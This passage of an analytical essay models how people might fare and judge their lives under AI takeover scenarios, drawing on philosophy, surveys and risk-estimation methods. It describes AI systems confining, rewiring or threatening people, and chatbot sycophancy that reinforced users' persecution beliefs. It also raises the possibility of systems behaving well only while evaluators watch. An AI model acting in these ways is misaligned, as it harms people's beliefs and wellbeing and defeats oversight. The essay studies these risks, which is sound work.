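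The calculation assumes that the losses can be added together, which may be wrong. It also applies only while people are comfortable. If people are neglected, those who have lost control can't move to a place with more food, demand medicine or bargain for better treatment. Each loss would then make the others more harmful, and we can't estimate their combined effect from data on people who lose a job in Germany.

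### What people say about life under AI

A few surveys have asked people about AI rule itself. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked readers whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve futures in his book they preferred. The Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, published results from the first 14,866 respondents. They were volunteers, and many presumably took part because the book interested them, so their answers can't represent the public.

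A person's favourite future is also weak evidence of what they think of the others. Someone who prefers "Egalitarian Utopia", where people share property and have a guaranteed income, may still think life under the "Benevolent Dictator" would be very good. A full ranking would be more useful because humanity ends in three of the twelve futures. In Conn's summary, these are "Conquerors", in which AI gets rid of people, "Descendants", in which people accept AIs as their successors and die out gracefully, and "Self-destruction". A respondent who ranked "Zookeeper" below all three would be judging captivity worse than extinction. Even that ranking would mix a judgement about the captives' lives with views about dignity and future generations.

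It would also be interesting to compare "Benevolent Dictator" with "Protector God", in which an AI steers events but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. If people strongly preferred the hidden ruler, that would suggest they mind feeling ruled more than actually being ruled.

More representative surveys have asked about policy. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, about three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, so the wording is worth checking, but the majorities are large, and most Americans evidently don't want to risk losing control.

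In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in eleven countries by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Respondents may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than trust in machines, and they answered before most people had used a chatbot. The result also doesn't show support for an AI-dominated future, because an algorithm that holds a few seats can be voted out.

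People can want to prevent AI rule and still want to go on living if it comes. Most people who would fight hard to stop a foreign invasion go on living after a defeat, and many later say that their lives are good. The people surveyed also grew up expecting humans to be in charge. Their great-grandchildren might consider a world run by AI normal, and would have no earlier freedom to miss.

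## If an AI made people content, would their approval count?

An AI could reduce the number of people who wish for non-existence by improving their lives, or by changing how they judge lives that stay the same. A woman in light custody might rate her life at 1 out of 10 and want to go on living only if she rated it at 2 or more. If the AI gives her more space, better company and interesting work, and her rating rises to 6, she is better off. But she would also want to go on living if she came to rate the same cramped life at 6, or if her threshold fell from 2 to 0. A survey that asked only whether she wanted to go on living would get a yes in all three cases.

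Her mind could change in several ways. She might get used to the compound, as many people get used to serious illness. The AI might persuade her that she is lucky to live there, and bring up her grandchildren to think the same. Or it might alter her brain, so that she wakes up one morning approving of everything it does. Most people would accept counting her approval if she had got used to the compound, but not if the AI had altered her brain. It is harder to say why, since her approval is sincere in both cases.

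### Sour grapes

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options. The political theorist Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that the fox's indifference can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. This is an objection to the view that only satisfying wants matters, which implies that keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm because he no longer wants them.

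According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's account is about how a preference forms and doesn't depend on any view of what is objectively good for people. The preference changes unconsciously, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster's fox would probably eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch, but a fox who had tried them and disliked them would still refuse.

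The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about people who have adapted to severe deprivation. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but fewer than 3% of widows described their health as bad or indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so they probably weren't healthier but had come to expect less. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a study of young people who rejected higher education, describes this kind of adaptation as self-abnegation. Sen and Nussbaum therefore consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. By that standard, light custody deprives people of something important even if they are content.

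### Who may dismiss a preference?

This reasoning can also let outsiders overrule people who are happy with lives the outsiders would dislike. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues against using it to dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives. Nearly everyone's preferences adjust to circumstances they didn't choose, such as their sex or where they grew up. People tend to find the adjustment suspicious only when they already think the circumstance is bad, and whether disability is bad for people is the question in dispute.

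Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), criticizes Nussbaum for relying on examples that seem obviously adaptive and never giving a clear account of the concept. A poor woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may know that she deserves more and be making the best bargain available to her. Khader keeps the concept, and thinks a preference deserves a closer look if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and the person would probably give it up under better conditions. She thinks outsiders should talk to the person before drawing conclusions.

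Jessica Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, describes the dilemma. Mistrusting people whom society already ignores is an injustice, but believing everyone who says they are satisfied can hide mistreatment. Elsewhere, Begon suggests separating the claim that a preference is a poor guide to what is best for someone from the claim that it is a poor guide to what others owe them. The second claim doesn't imply that the person is irrational. A man who uses a wheelchair and never goes to the theatre may be right that he is happy without it, and still be entitled to a ramp there.

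Under AI rule, a contented captive can have a life well worth living and still be entitled to her freedom. Her approval is then good evidence that she doesn't prefer non-existence, but it doesn't justify confining her.

### People who have known nothing else

Suppose the woman's granddaughter grows up in the compound and loves it. Elster's account doesn't fit her well, because she has never wanted to leave and so has no frustration to relieve. Sen and Nussbaum's concern fits better, since she may think a person can expect very little from life.

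On the other hand, everyone grows up within limits. Most people today don't feel deprived because they can't live for 300 years or visit other stars. If visitors from a richer civilisation told them their contentment was therefore a mistake, they could reasonably object. The granddaughter could object in the same way to anyone who dismissed her view because of where she was born.

One difference is that nobody limited human lifespans and then taught people to accept the limit, whereas an AI that controls schools, films and news could choose what the granddaughter hears in order to win her approval. Parents and governments do this too, but most children eventually meet people who disagree with them. Her approval is weak evidence if the AI keeps her from finding out how people used to live or talking to people who hate the compound, or punishes her for changing her mind. If she is free to do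 all this and still likes living there, her view deserves as much respect as anyone's.

But weak evidence that she is content isn't evidence that she would prefer not to exist. If the AI hid the outside world from her, that world is probably better than the compound. Learning the truth might make her want to leave, but that is very different from wanting not to exist. This reply is less convincing for people who live in hunger or pain and say they don't mind. If they stopped playing down their suffering, some of them might well judge their lives to be worse than not existing.

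### The experience machine

An AI could also keep people content by giving them false lives. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that can provide any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Users float in a tank and don't remember plugging in. Nozick expected most people to refuse and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

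Most people do refuse the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. However, some may have refused for reasons Nozick meant to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored parts of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Philosophers don't seem any less likely to do this.

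Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by telling students to imagine that they were already in the machine and asking whether they would leave. In later experiments, researchers asked what a stranger named Boris should do.

| Situation | Share who chose the machine |
|---|---|
| You are in reality and can plug in (Weijers) | 16% |
| You are in the machine, and your real life is in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
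| You are in the machine, and in real life you are a millionaire in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris has spent half his life in the machine, where life is far more enjoyable (Weijers) | 55% |
| Boris has spent half his life in the machine, and would be equally happy in reality (Rowland) | 10% |

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In the 2025 chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he still argues that this bias and an aversion to risk may explain why people refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the prison result in support of the status quo explanation, but doesn't mention the prison. That result is weak evidence, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, but only about 24 people answered each version. Leaving the machine might also have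 meant losing everyone they knew, which is a good reason to stay.

An earlier version of the Boris experiment measured the effect of the status quo more directly. Weijers found that 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when told he had already spent half his life there, compared with 48% of 93 students told he was in reality. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the expected direction about one time in twenty. Attachment to the status quo therefore probably explains part of the refusal to plug in, but much of the difference between 16% and 55% seems to come from other changes, such as choosing for a stranger.

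Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suspected that people chose the machine for Boris because it offered so much more pleasure. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. That objection is too strong, because participants had to explain their choice and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People seem to value contact with reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

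None of these experiments included a choice between the machine and no life at all. Someone can prefer reality to the machine and still much prefer the machine to death. De Brigard's students imagined learning that they were already in a machine, and even those who wanted to leave were choosing another life. So people who discovered that an AI had completely deceived them might not prefer non-existence. But they could react far worse than these experiments suggest. In a later version of his scenario, Nozick imagined that friendly aliens provide the machines, whereas people in an AI-dominated future might learn that the AI had killed their families before putting them in the tank.

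### Influence that people welcome

An AI might make people content without a tank or any plan to deceive them, if they like having it think for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Under the study's definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Deferring to someone else doesn't count by itself, so a patient who sensibly follows a doctor's advice isn't disempowered. Even a prisoner can avoid this kind of disempowerment by understanding his situation and acting on his own values.

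Another Claude model rated the conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some form of disempowerment. Signs that users had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations.

In one pattern, a user suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, the chatbot emphatically agreed, and the user came back with a more elaborate theory. The chatbot invented information much less often than it engaged in this kind of *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. It mostly strengthened beliefs that users already had.

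In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment had an above-average share of positive ratings. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users showed no regret. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then feeling that it wasn't really from them. People can notice when a message doesn't sound like them, but they have no similar cue that a belief is false, because it feels the same as a true one.

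This matters because developers often train AIs with a "preference model", which predicts what answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. This barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. Training on approval therefore might not make the problem much worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

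Influence from an AI can also improve people's judgement. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. An AI this persuasive could presumably also convince people of false claims.

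The ratings are imperfect evidence, since they apply to whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them. Liking a flattering conversation is very different from being content with life under AI rule. Still, the ratings show that people can approve of an AI that is making their judgement worse, even if nobody built it to deceive them. If humans gradually lost power to AI systems that had learned to seek approval, many people might feel well served without understanding what was happening to them.

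### When changing a mind counts as killing

Direct alteration of the brain is the most extreme case. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines death to include changes made without a person's consent that the person would consider as bad as dying, or that make them an extremely different person. He excludes changes that people choose with full information, even if they end up very inhuman.

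Some philosophers have raised a similar worry about the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ben Bramble's concern that erasing someone's memory of plugging in might replace their consciousness with a different one. Christopher Belshaw adds that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to be a great novelist would notice something odd, unless the machine had drastically altered their mind. The encyclopedia replies that Nozick's scenario implies that the user survives as the same person. That is a fair reply for a thought experiment, but a real AI might well alter people so much that they would no longer be the same people.

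Consent also explains why altering someone's mood can be acceptable. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 53% of participants said they would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without changing how they perceive the world, while only 29% said they would enter the experience machine. Someone who chooses such a pill to relieve despair is getting treatment.

Greenblatt's definition is reasonable for someone whose memories, loyalties and character all disappear at once, but less convincing for smaller changes. People tend to overestimate how bad an unfamiliar condition would be, so they might be wrong that a particular alteration would be as bad as death. Religious conversions and brain injuries can change people profoundly, yet their families rarely regard them as dead. The definition also doesn't cover descendants whom an AI designs to be content from birth, because they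 have no earlier self to replace.

If rewired people count as dead, the question doesn't apply to them. Suppose P(D), the probability of an AI-dominated future, is 40%, and there are ten equally likely futures of this kind. In one, everyone strongly prefers non-existence. In another, the AI has rewired everyone to approve of it. In the other eight, people are unaltered and glad to be alive.

| | Rewired people are alive | Rewired people are dead |
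|---|---|---|
| P(D) | 40% | 36% |
| P(most \| D) | 1/10 = 10% | 1/9 = 11% |
| P(D and most) | 4% | 4% |

In the right-hand column, the future with the rewired people no longer counts as AI-dominated, because an AI-dominated future requires at least some living humans. This raises P(most | D) slightly, although nobody's life has changed. P(D and most) is the same in both columns, so it leaves out what happened to the rewired people under either definition. Anyone who uses Greenblatt's definition should report such futures together with extinction so that the estimate doesn't omit them.

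### How to count them

The best rule is to count everyone who is alive in the ordinary sense, including people whose minds an AI has altered. They count towards F, the fraction who strongly prefer non-existence, only if that preference is their own settled and informed judgement. A second figure, M, should be the share of people whose approval the AI has manufactured by deceiving them, keeping other views from them, or altering their brains without consent. M should exclude people who have simply adapted, or who grew up under AI rule with access to other views.

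Nobody knows what the people in M would think if the AI had left their minds alone. Even if all of them would prefer not to exist, the total would be no higher than F + M, so an estimate can give F as its main figure and F + M as an upper limit.

Suppose an AI rules 1,000 people. Of these, 700 are content, either because they adapted or because they grew up that way, and are free to hear other views. The AI has rewired another 200 to approve of it. Before the rewiring, 150 of those 200 would have considered their present lives worse than no life. The remaining 100 people have never come to terms with their situation, and 60 of them strongly prefer not to exist.

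| Rule | Calculation | Share who prefer non-existence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the present judgement of everyone alive | 60/1,000 | 6% |
| Treat rewired people as dead | 60/800 | 7.5% |
| Use the earlier judgement of rewired people | (60 + 150)/1,000 | 21% |
| Ignore everyone who has adapted or whom the AI has rewired | 60/100 | 60% |

Under the recommended rule, F is 6%, M is 20%, and the upper limit is 26%. Using people's earlier judgements gives a figure within this range, but it requires guessing what they would have thought. It also doesn't work for people an AI designed before birth.

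Ignoring everyone who has adapted gives a much higher figure, and would class this as a future in which most people prefer not to exist. That is hard to accept when 700 of the 1,000 want to live and are free to change their minds. Ignoring them amounts to assuming that they secretly agree with the 100 people who never adapted.

The main figure can also be misleading on its own. If an AI rewired everyone, F would be zero and M would be 100%, so an estimate that left out M would make this look like an excellent future. Greenblatt gives only an 8% chance that a takeover leads to many deaths because AI systems want to kill or transform people, and rewiring would account for only part of that 8%. Deception and control over what people hear are much easier, so they would probably account for most of M.

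## How can the evidence be combined into a probability?

An estimate of F, the fraction of people who strongly prefer not to exist, has to combine evidence about what an AI might do with people and how people judge their lives. One way to do this is to assign each of the five scenarios a probability and separately estimate the share of people in it who would have that preference.

### A worked example

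Let *w* be the probability of a scenario, given that AI dominates, and let *s* be the average share of people in that scenario who would strongly prefer not to exist. P(one | D), the chance that a randomly chosen person in an AI-dominated future has this preference, is the sum of *w* × *s* over the five scenarios. The numbers below are illustrative, not findings.

| Scenario | Probability given D (*w*) | Share with the preference (*s*) | *w* × *s* |
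|---|---|---|---|
| Light custody | 55% | 3% | 1.65% |
| Generous care | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Neglect | 12% | 20% | 2.40% |
| Use | 6% | 60% | 3.60% |
| Hostile treatment | 2% | 95% | 1.90% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.80% |

P(one | D) is therefore about 10%. The share of people with the preference exceeds one half only in the cases of use and hostile treatment, so P(most | D), the chance that most people in an AI-dominated future have it, is 6% + 2% = 8%. If the probability of an AI-dominated future were 40%, P(D and most) would be 0.40 × 0.08, or about 3%. The shares include people whose minds an AI has altered, and anyone making an estimate should report manufactured approval separately.

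The use scenario adds the most to the total, although its probability is only 6%. Light custody adds nearly as much as hostile treatment because it is much more likely.

The evidence constrains fairly well the share of people who would prefer not to exist under generous care. By the new British scores, 1.2% of adults in England are in a state of health worse than death, and about 1% of older Swedes are both in such a state and unhappy. Better medicine could lower this share and grief after a takeover could raise it, but 10% would be surprising.

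The 3% for light custody is less certain. Among locked-in patients who answered the question, 7% wished for euthanasia, and people who lose their jobs usually stay well above the neutral point. But nobody has studied people who are comfortable, confined and certain they will never get out. A share of 10% is easy to imagine, though 50% would contradict most of what is known about adaptation.

The closest comparison for neglect may be the terminally ill patients Chochinov studied, 8.5% of whom had a serious and persistent desire for death. These patients had doctors and painkillers, which neglected people might lack, but they also knew they were dying. The share of neglected people who would prefer not to exist could plausibly be 5% or 40%.

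The shares for use and hostile treatment are guesses, because records from camps and plantations are too unreliable to supply them. The probabilities of the scenarios are also guesses. There are reasons to think light custody is more likely than use, and use more likely than hostile treatment, but they don't show by how much.

Changing one guess at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | P(one \| D) | P(most \| D) |
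|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 8% |
| Share in light custody is 9%, not 3% | 13.1% | 8% |
| Share in neglect is 55%, not 20% | 14.0% | 20% |
| Share in use is 40%, not 60% | 8.6% | 2% |
| Share in hostile treatment is 55%, not 95% | 9.0% | 8% |
| 10 points of probability move from light custody to use | 15.5% | 18% |

A large error about life under hostile treatment hardly changes P(one | D), but a much smaller error about light custody raises it by more than three percentage points. P(most | D), by contrast, jumps whenever a share crosses one half. It differs by a factor of four between a share of 40% and a share of 60%, and nobody knows which of the two is right.

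The jump occurs partly because the example treats all futures within a scenario as alike. Suppose a fifth of neglect futures are famines in which 80% of people have the preference, and 5% have it in the rest. The average is still 20%, so P(one | D) stays the same, but the famines add 2.4 percentage points (0.12 × 0.20) to P(most | D).

### Counting people instead of futures

In this calculation, a future with a million inhabitants counts as much as an equally likely one with a trillion. That is right for P(one | D), but someone who cares about the total number of people with terrible lives might instead weight each scenario by its average population, *n*:

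person-weighted share = sum of (*w* × *n* × *s*) ÷ sum of (*w* × *n*)

Suppose hostile futures hold 100 times as many people as the others, perhaps because an AI creates vast numbers of simulated humans to threaten a rival that cares about them. With a population of 1 in every other scenario, the numerator is 0.079 + (0.02 × 100 × 0.95) = 1.979, and the denominator is 0.98 + (0.02 × 100) = 2.98. The person-weighted share is about 66%, although hostile treatment has only a 2% probability.

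An AI that treats people well might also let them multiply. If the hundredfold population lived under generous care instead, the person-weighted share would be 1.3%. The same probabilities and shares can therefore give anything from about 1% to 66%, depending on a guess about population size that almost no evidence supports.

The person-weighted share is also very sensitive to the probability of the populous scenario. Suppose hostile treatment again has the hundredfold population, but its probability drops from 2% to 0.2%, with the other 1.8 points moved to light custody. P(one | D) falls only from about 10% to 8%, while the person-weighted share falls from 66% to 22%. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the probability of hostile treatment is 2% or 0.2%.

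P(one | D) is more stable, but it doesn't suit every purpose. Policymakers who aim to prevent as much misery as possible have to consider populous futures even if they are unlikely. Anyone who gives a person-weighted figure should state the assumed populations next to it, since they may account for most of the result.

### Where such estimates go wrong

A common error is to count only people who live long enough to answer a survey. Suppose 1,000 people live under neglect and 400 of them strongly prefer not to exist. Over ten years, hunger and illness kill 300 of the 400 and 100 of the other 600. A survey would then find that 100 of the 600 survivors have the preference, or 17%, but F is 40% because it covers everyone who lived under AI control.

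The available evidence has the same bias. People who wrote memoirs of the camps had survived them, and the survey of locked-in patients missed those who couldn't communicate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an extreme version called the "anthropic shadow". If a past catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so history can make such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

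F also shouldn't include people who die during a takeover, since most of them may have wanted to live. This means F could be very low even if a takeover killed billions, as long as the survivors were content. An estimate of F therefore needs an estimate of deaths beside it.

It is also a mistake to treat linked conditions as independent. An AI's use of people leads to terrible lives only if four conditions hold, including that the AI gains from treating people badly and that none of its other goals protects them. An AI that gains from mistreating people may well have no goal that protects them, since such a goal would already have made it hold back. Giving each condition a 50% chance and multiplying them as if they were independent produces 6%. If the probabilities are instead 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the product is 17%.

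*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that you can multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that, given that catastrophe, humanity permanently loses its future. This doesn't require assuming independence, as long as both figures concern the same catastrophe.

That condition is easy to break when the figures come from different people. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying a group's median answers can give a different result from the median of its members' own conclusions. Here is an invented example with three experts:

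| Expert | P(D) | P(most \| D) | P(D and most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 1% |

Multiplying the medians for P(D) and P(most | D) gives 10%, but the median of the experts' own conclusions is 1%. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, advises users of its database not to combine estimates without carefully checking how they might interact.

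People can also give too much weight to vivid scenarios. A sadistic AI is easier to remember than one that repairs a village's water supply and otherwise leaves people alone. Beard and colleagues cite a warning by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom about two biases that probably affect surveys of this kind. Under the availability heuristic, people overestimate the probability of things that come easily to mind. Under unpacking bias, they give a category more probability when someone lists its parts. A person who gives hostile treatment 2% might read about threats, vengeful dictators, spiteful personas and flipped signs, and then give each of them 1%, which doubles the total to 4% without any new evidence. Describing the dull, tolerable futures in as much detail as the terrible ones may help.

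### One number or a range?

The evidence doesn't justify the decimal place in 9.8%, and other people could fill in the same table very differently. In the two illustrative versions below, each cell gives the probability of the scenario times the share with the preference.

| Scenario | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Light custody | 50% × 1% | 50% × 10% |
| Generous care | 42% × 0.5% | 10% × 2% |
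| Neglect | 6% × 5% | 20% × 40% |
| Use | 1.8% × 40% | 15% × 80% |
| Hostile treatment | 0.2% × 90% | 5% × 100% |
| P(one \| D) | about 2% | about 30% |

Beard and colleagues note that combining the extremes of several ranges tends to overstate uncertainty, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. This suggests that 2% to 30% is a little too wide for someone who thinks these are the extremes for each number. But the errors here are probably linked, because a person who is too hopeful about whether AI will care for people will be too hopeful about most of the numbers in the table.

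*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, argues that a single estimate of the risk can be seriously misleading. Its author asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe in which AI escapes human control. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying randomly chosen answers to the six questions. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and at least 50% in around 5% of them. Many results were low because one very low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers to the other questions can't fully make up for it.

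The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of these results, which is easy to mistake for the overall probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a risk is 1% or 19%. The geometric mean is about 4%, but the event will happen 10% of the time, so 10% is the figure to use when betting or choosing a policy. The essay is right that the spread is informative. If people probably face either a very small risk or a very large one, it's worth spending a lot to find out which. The author also admits that the method is very sensitive to links between the steps, which random mixing of answers ignores.

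The sum in the worked example is less lopsided than a long product. If the share in use turned out to be zero, P(one | D) would fall from 9.8% to 6.2%, not to zero. But there is just as much reason to give a range, because it shows readers how much the estimate could change as people learn more.

Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports how likely an outcome is separately from its confidence in that estimate. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. In the worked example, someone who held those views could report a probability of about 10% with low confidence. By contrast, a 10% chance of drawing a particular ball from an urn of ten deserves high confidence.

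### Reference classes, experts and scenario models

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of the probability of catastrophes and rated the methods behind them. They stress that the ratings are informal.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
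| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |

Reference classes are closest to the extrapolations in the first row. They can seem more objective than they are. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

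Estimates of what life under AI would be like depend largely on the choice of reference class. Farm animals suggest that a stronger species will accept terrible lives for a weaker one, while pets suggest the opposite. Reference classes are more useful for estimating how people would judge their lives, because many people have lived with paralysis, poverty or confinement, though none under a ruling AI.

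Experts can consider reasons that don't appear in any past case, but their opinions are hard to check. Beard and colleagues found that every source in their review that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Superforecasters don't solve this problem, because their accuracy falls significantly for events more than a year away, and nobody can score a forecast about the wishes of people who may live in 2150.

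Agreement among forecasters can be misleading too. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for AI researchers asked the same question. The models' answers are weaker evidence than those of 241 extra experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping texts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Human experts who read the same few essays have a milder form of this problem.

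Structured elicitation tries to improve expert opinions before averaging them. In a Delphi study, experts anonymously give estimates and reasons, read each other's responses, and can then revise their estimates. Beard and colleagues called for more structured elicitation on AI, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has since used three Delphi rounds. It still describes its results as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to its scale of harm could move some risks across its 10% threshold.

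Good questions can also help experts think about outcomes they would rather dismiss. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim, a risk researcher, interviewed specialists in infectious disease who doubted that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why this was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. Only one still insisted that it could not happen. If an expert gives hostile treatment a probability of zero, an interviewer could similarly ask what would have to be true for it to occur. The interviewer should also ask the expert how an AI-dominated future could go well, because describing only the bad outcome would encourage the bias towards vivid scenarios.

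*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi process called IDEA, in which experts investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It notes that the experts' confidence intervals reflect only their uncertainty within the model. If the worked example omitted an important sixth scenario, the intervals for the other five would not reveal the omission, even if the experts gave them with perfect honesty.

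People who use a scenario model have to say where their number comes from. The worked example is very simple and has most of the weaknesses that Beard and colleagues find in toy models. Fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a system could fail, are more detailed but handle linked causes badly. A Bayesian network represents those links directly. It might begin with an estimate of how much an AI cares about people, then give the probability of confinement or mistreatment for each level of concern. Changing the first estimate would automatically change all the others.

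However, Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is sparse, the starting probabilities strongly affect a network's results. An elaborate network for this question might only hide the guesses it relies on. A better plan is to keep the model small, use reference classes to estimate how people would judge their lives, and ask a varied group of experts how the AI would behave.

### What would change the estimate?

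Some observations should raise P(one | D):

- In tests of bargaining, AI agents often bind themselves to carry out threats against people.
- Countries where AI has replaced most workers let those people's incomes fall below what they need to live, although the economy is growing.
- A long study of people in comfortable but permanent confinement finds that their wish to go on living weakens every year.

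Others should lower it:

- Robots learn to do nearly all physical work cheaply before any AI is in a position to seize power, so an AI would have little use for human labour.
- AI agents reliably adopt surrogate goals that make failed negotiations harmless to people.
- A survey that reaches nearly every locked-in patient finds that few of them wish to die.

Cheap robots would also speed up gradual disempowerment, so they might make neglect more likely while making use less likely.

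Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each scenario is proportional to its old probability times the chance of the observation if that scenario is going to happen. Suppose evaluators find that the most capable AI systems regularly give up part of their own goals to avoid harming people who can't reward or punish them. The chances given below for this finding are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Old probability | Chance of this result | Product | New probability |
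|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light custody | 55% | 40% | 22.0% | 53.7% |
| Generous care | 25% | 60% | 15.0% | 36.6% |
| Neglect | 12% | 20% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| Use | 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Hostile treatment | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The products add up to 41%, and dividing each by 41% gives the last column. With the original shares, P(one | D) falls from 9.8% to 5.8%, and P(most | D) falls from 8% to 3.9%.

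This update assumes that the systems didn't behave well merely because they knew evaluators were watching. If they might have, the result would be more likely even in the bad scenarios. The update depends on how much more likely the result is in good futures than in bad ones, so it would then be much smaller. Raising the result's chance in neglect, use and hostile treatment from 20% to 35% leaves P(one | D) at 8.1%.

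The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence in the other direction. An observation can also change P(D). If AI systems seemed kind, P(one | D) would fall, but P(D) might rise because people would hand over power more readily.

### What is the number for?

The risk analyst Seth Baum observes in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that decision-makers often care less about the number than about the analysis behind it. A government drafting rules for AI might learn more from seeing how much the estimate depends on light custody than from the 10% itself. It could then try to ensure that people keep control over their homes, schools and towns.

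Some choices do require a comparison between extinction and bad survival. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, provide a starting point. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept to gain the wealth that a well-aligned ruling AI could create. In their model, AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability *p*₁, takes over with probability *p*₂, and is misaligned with probability *p*₃. If it starts out aligned, it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change with probability *p*₄. Each figure assumes the earlier steps, so the probability of doom is:

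*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If AI is certain to take over, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are both 30%, this is 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.30) = 51%. "Doom" here covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, but the welfare calculations treat both as death, with a value of zero.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Let *C* be a person's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. If wellbeing is the logarithm of *C*, which can rise without limit, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction, given 30% annual growth under AI and future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year. If wellbeing is 1 − 1/*C*, which can never exceed 1, the planner would accept only about one chance in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner consider the second formula more realistic.

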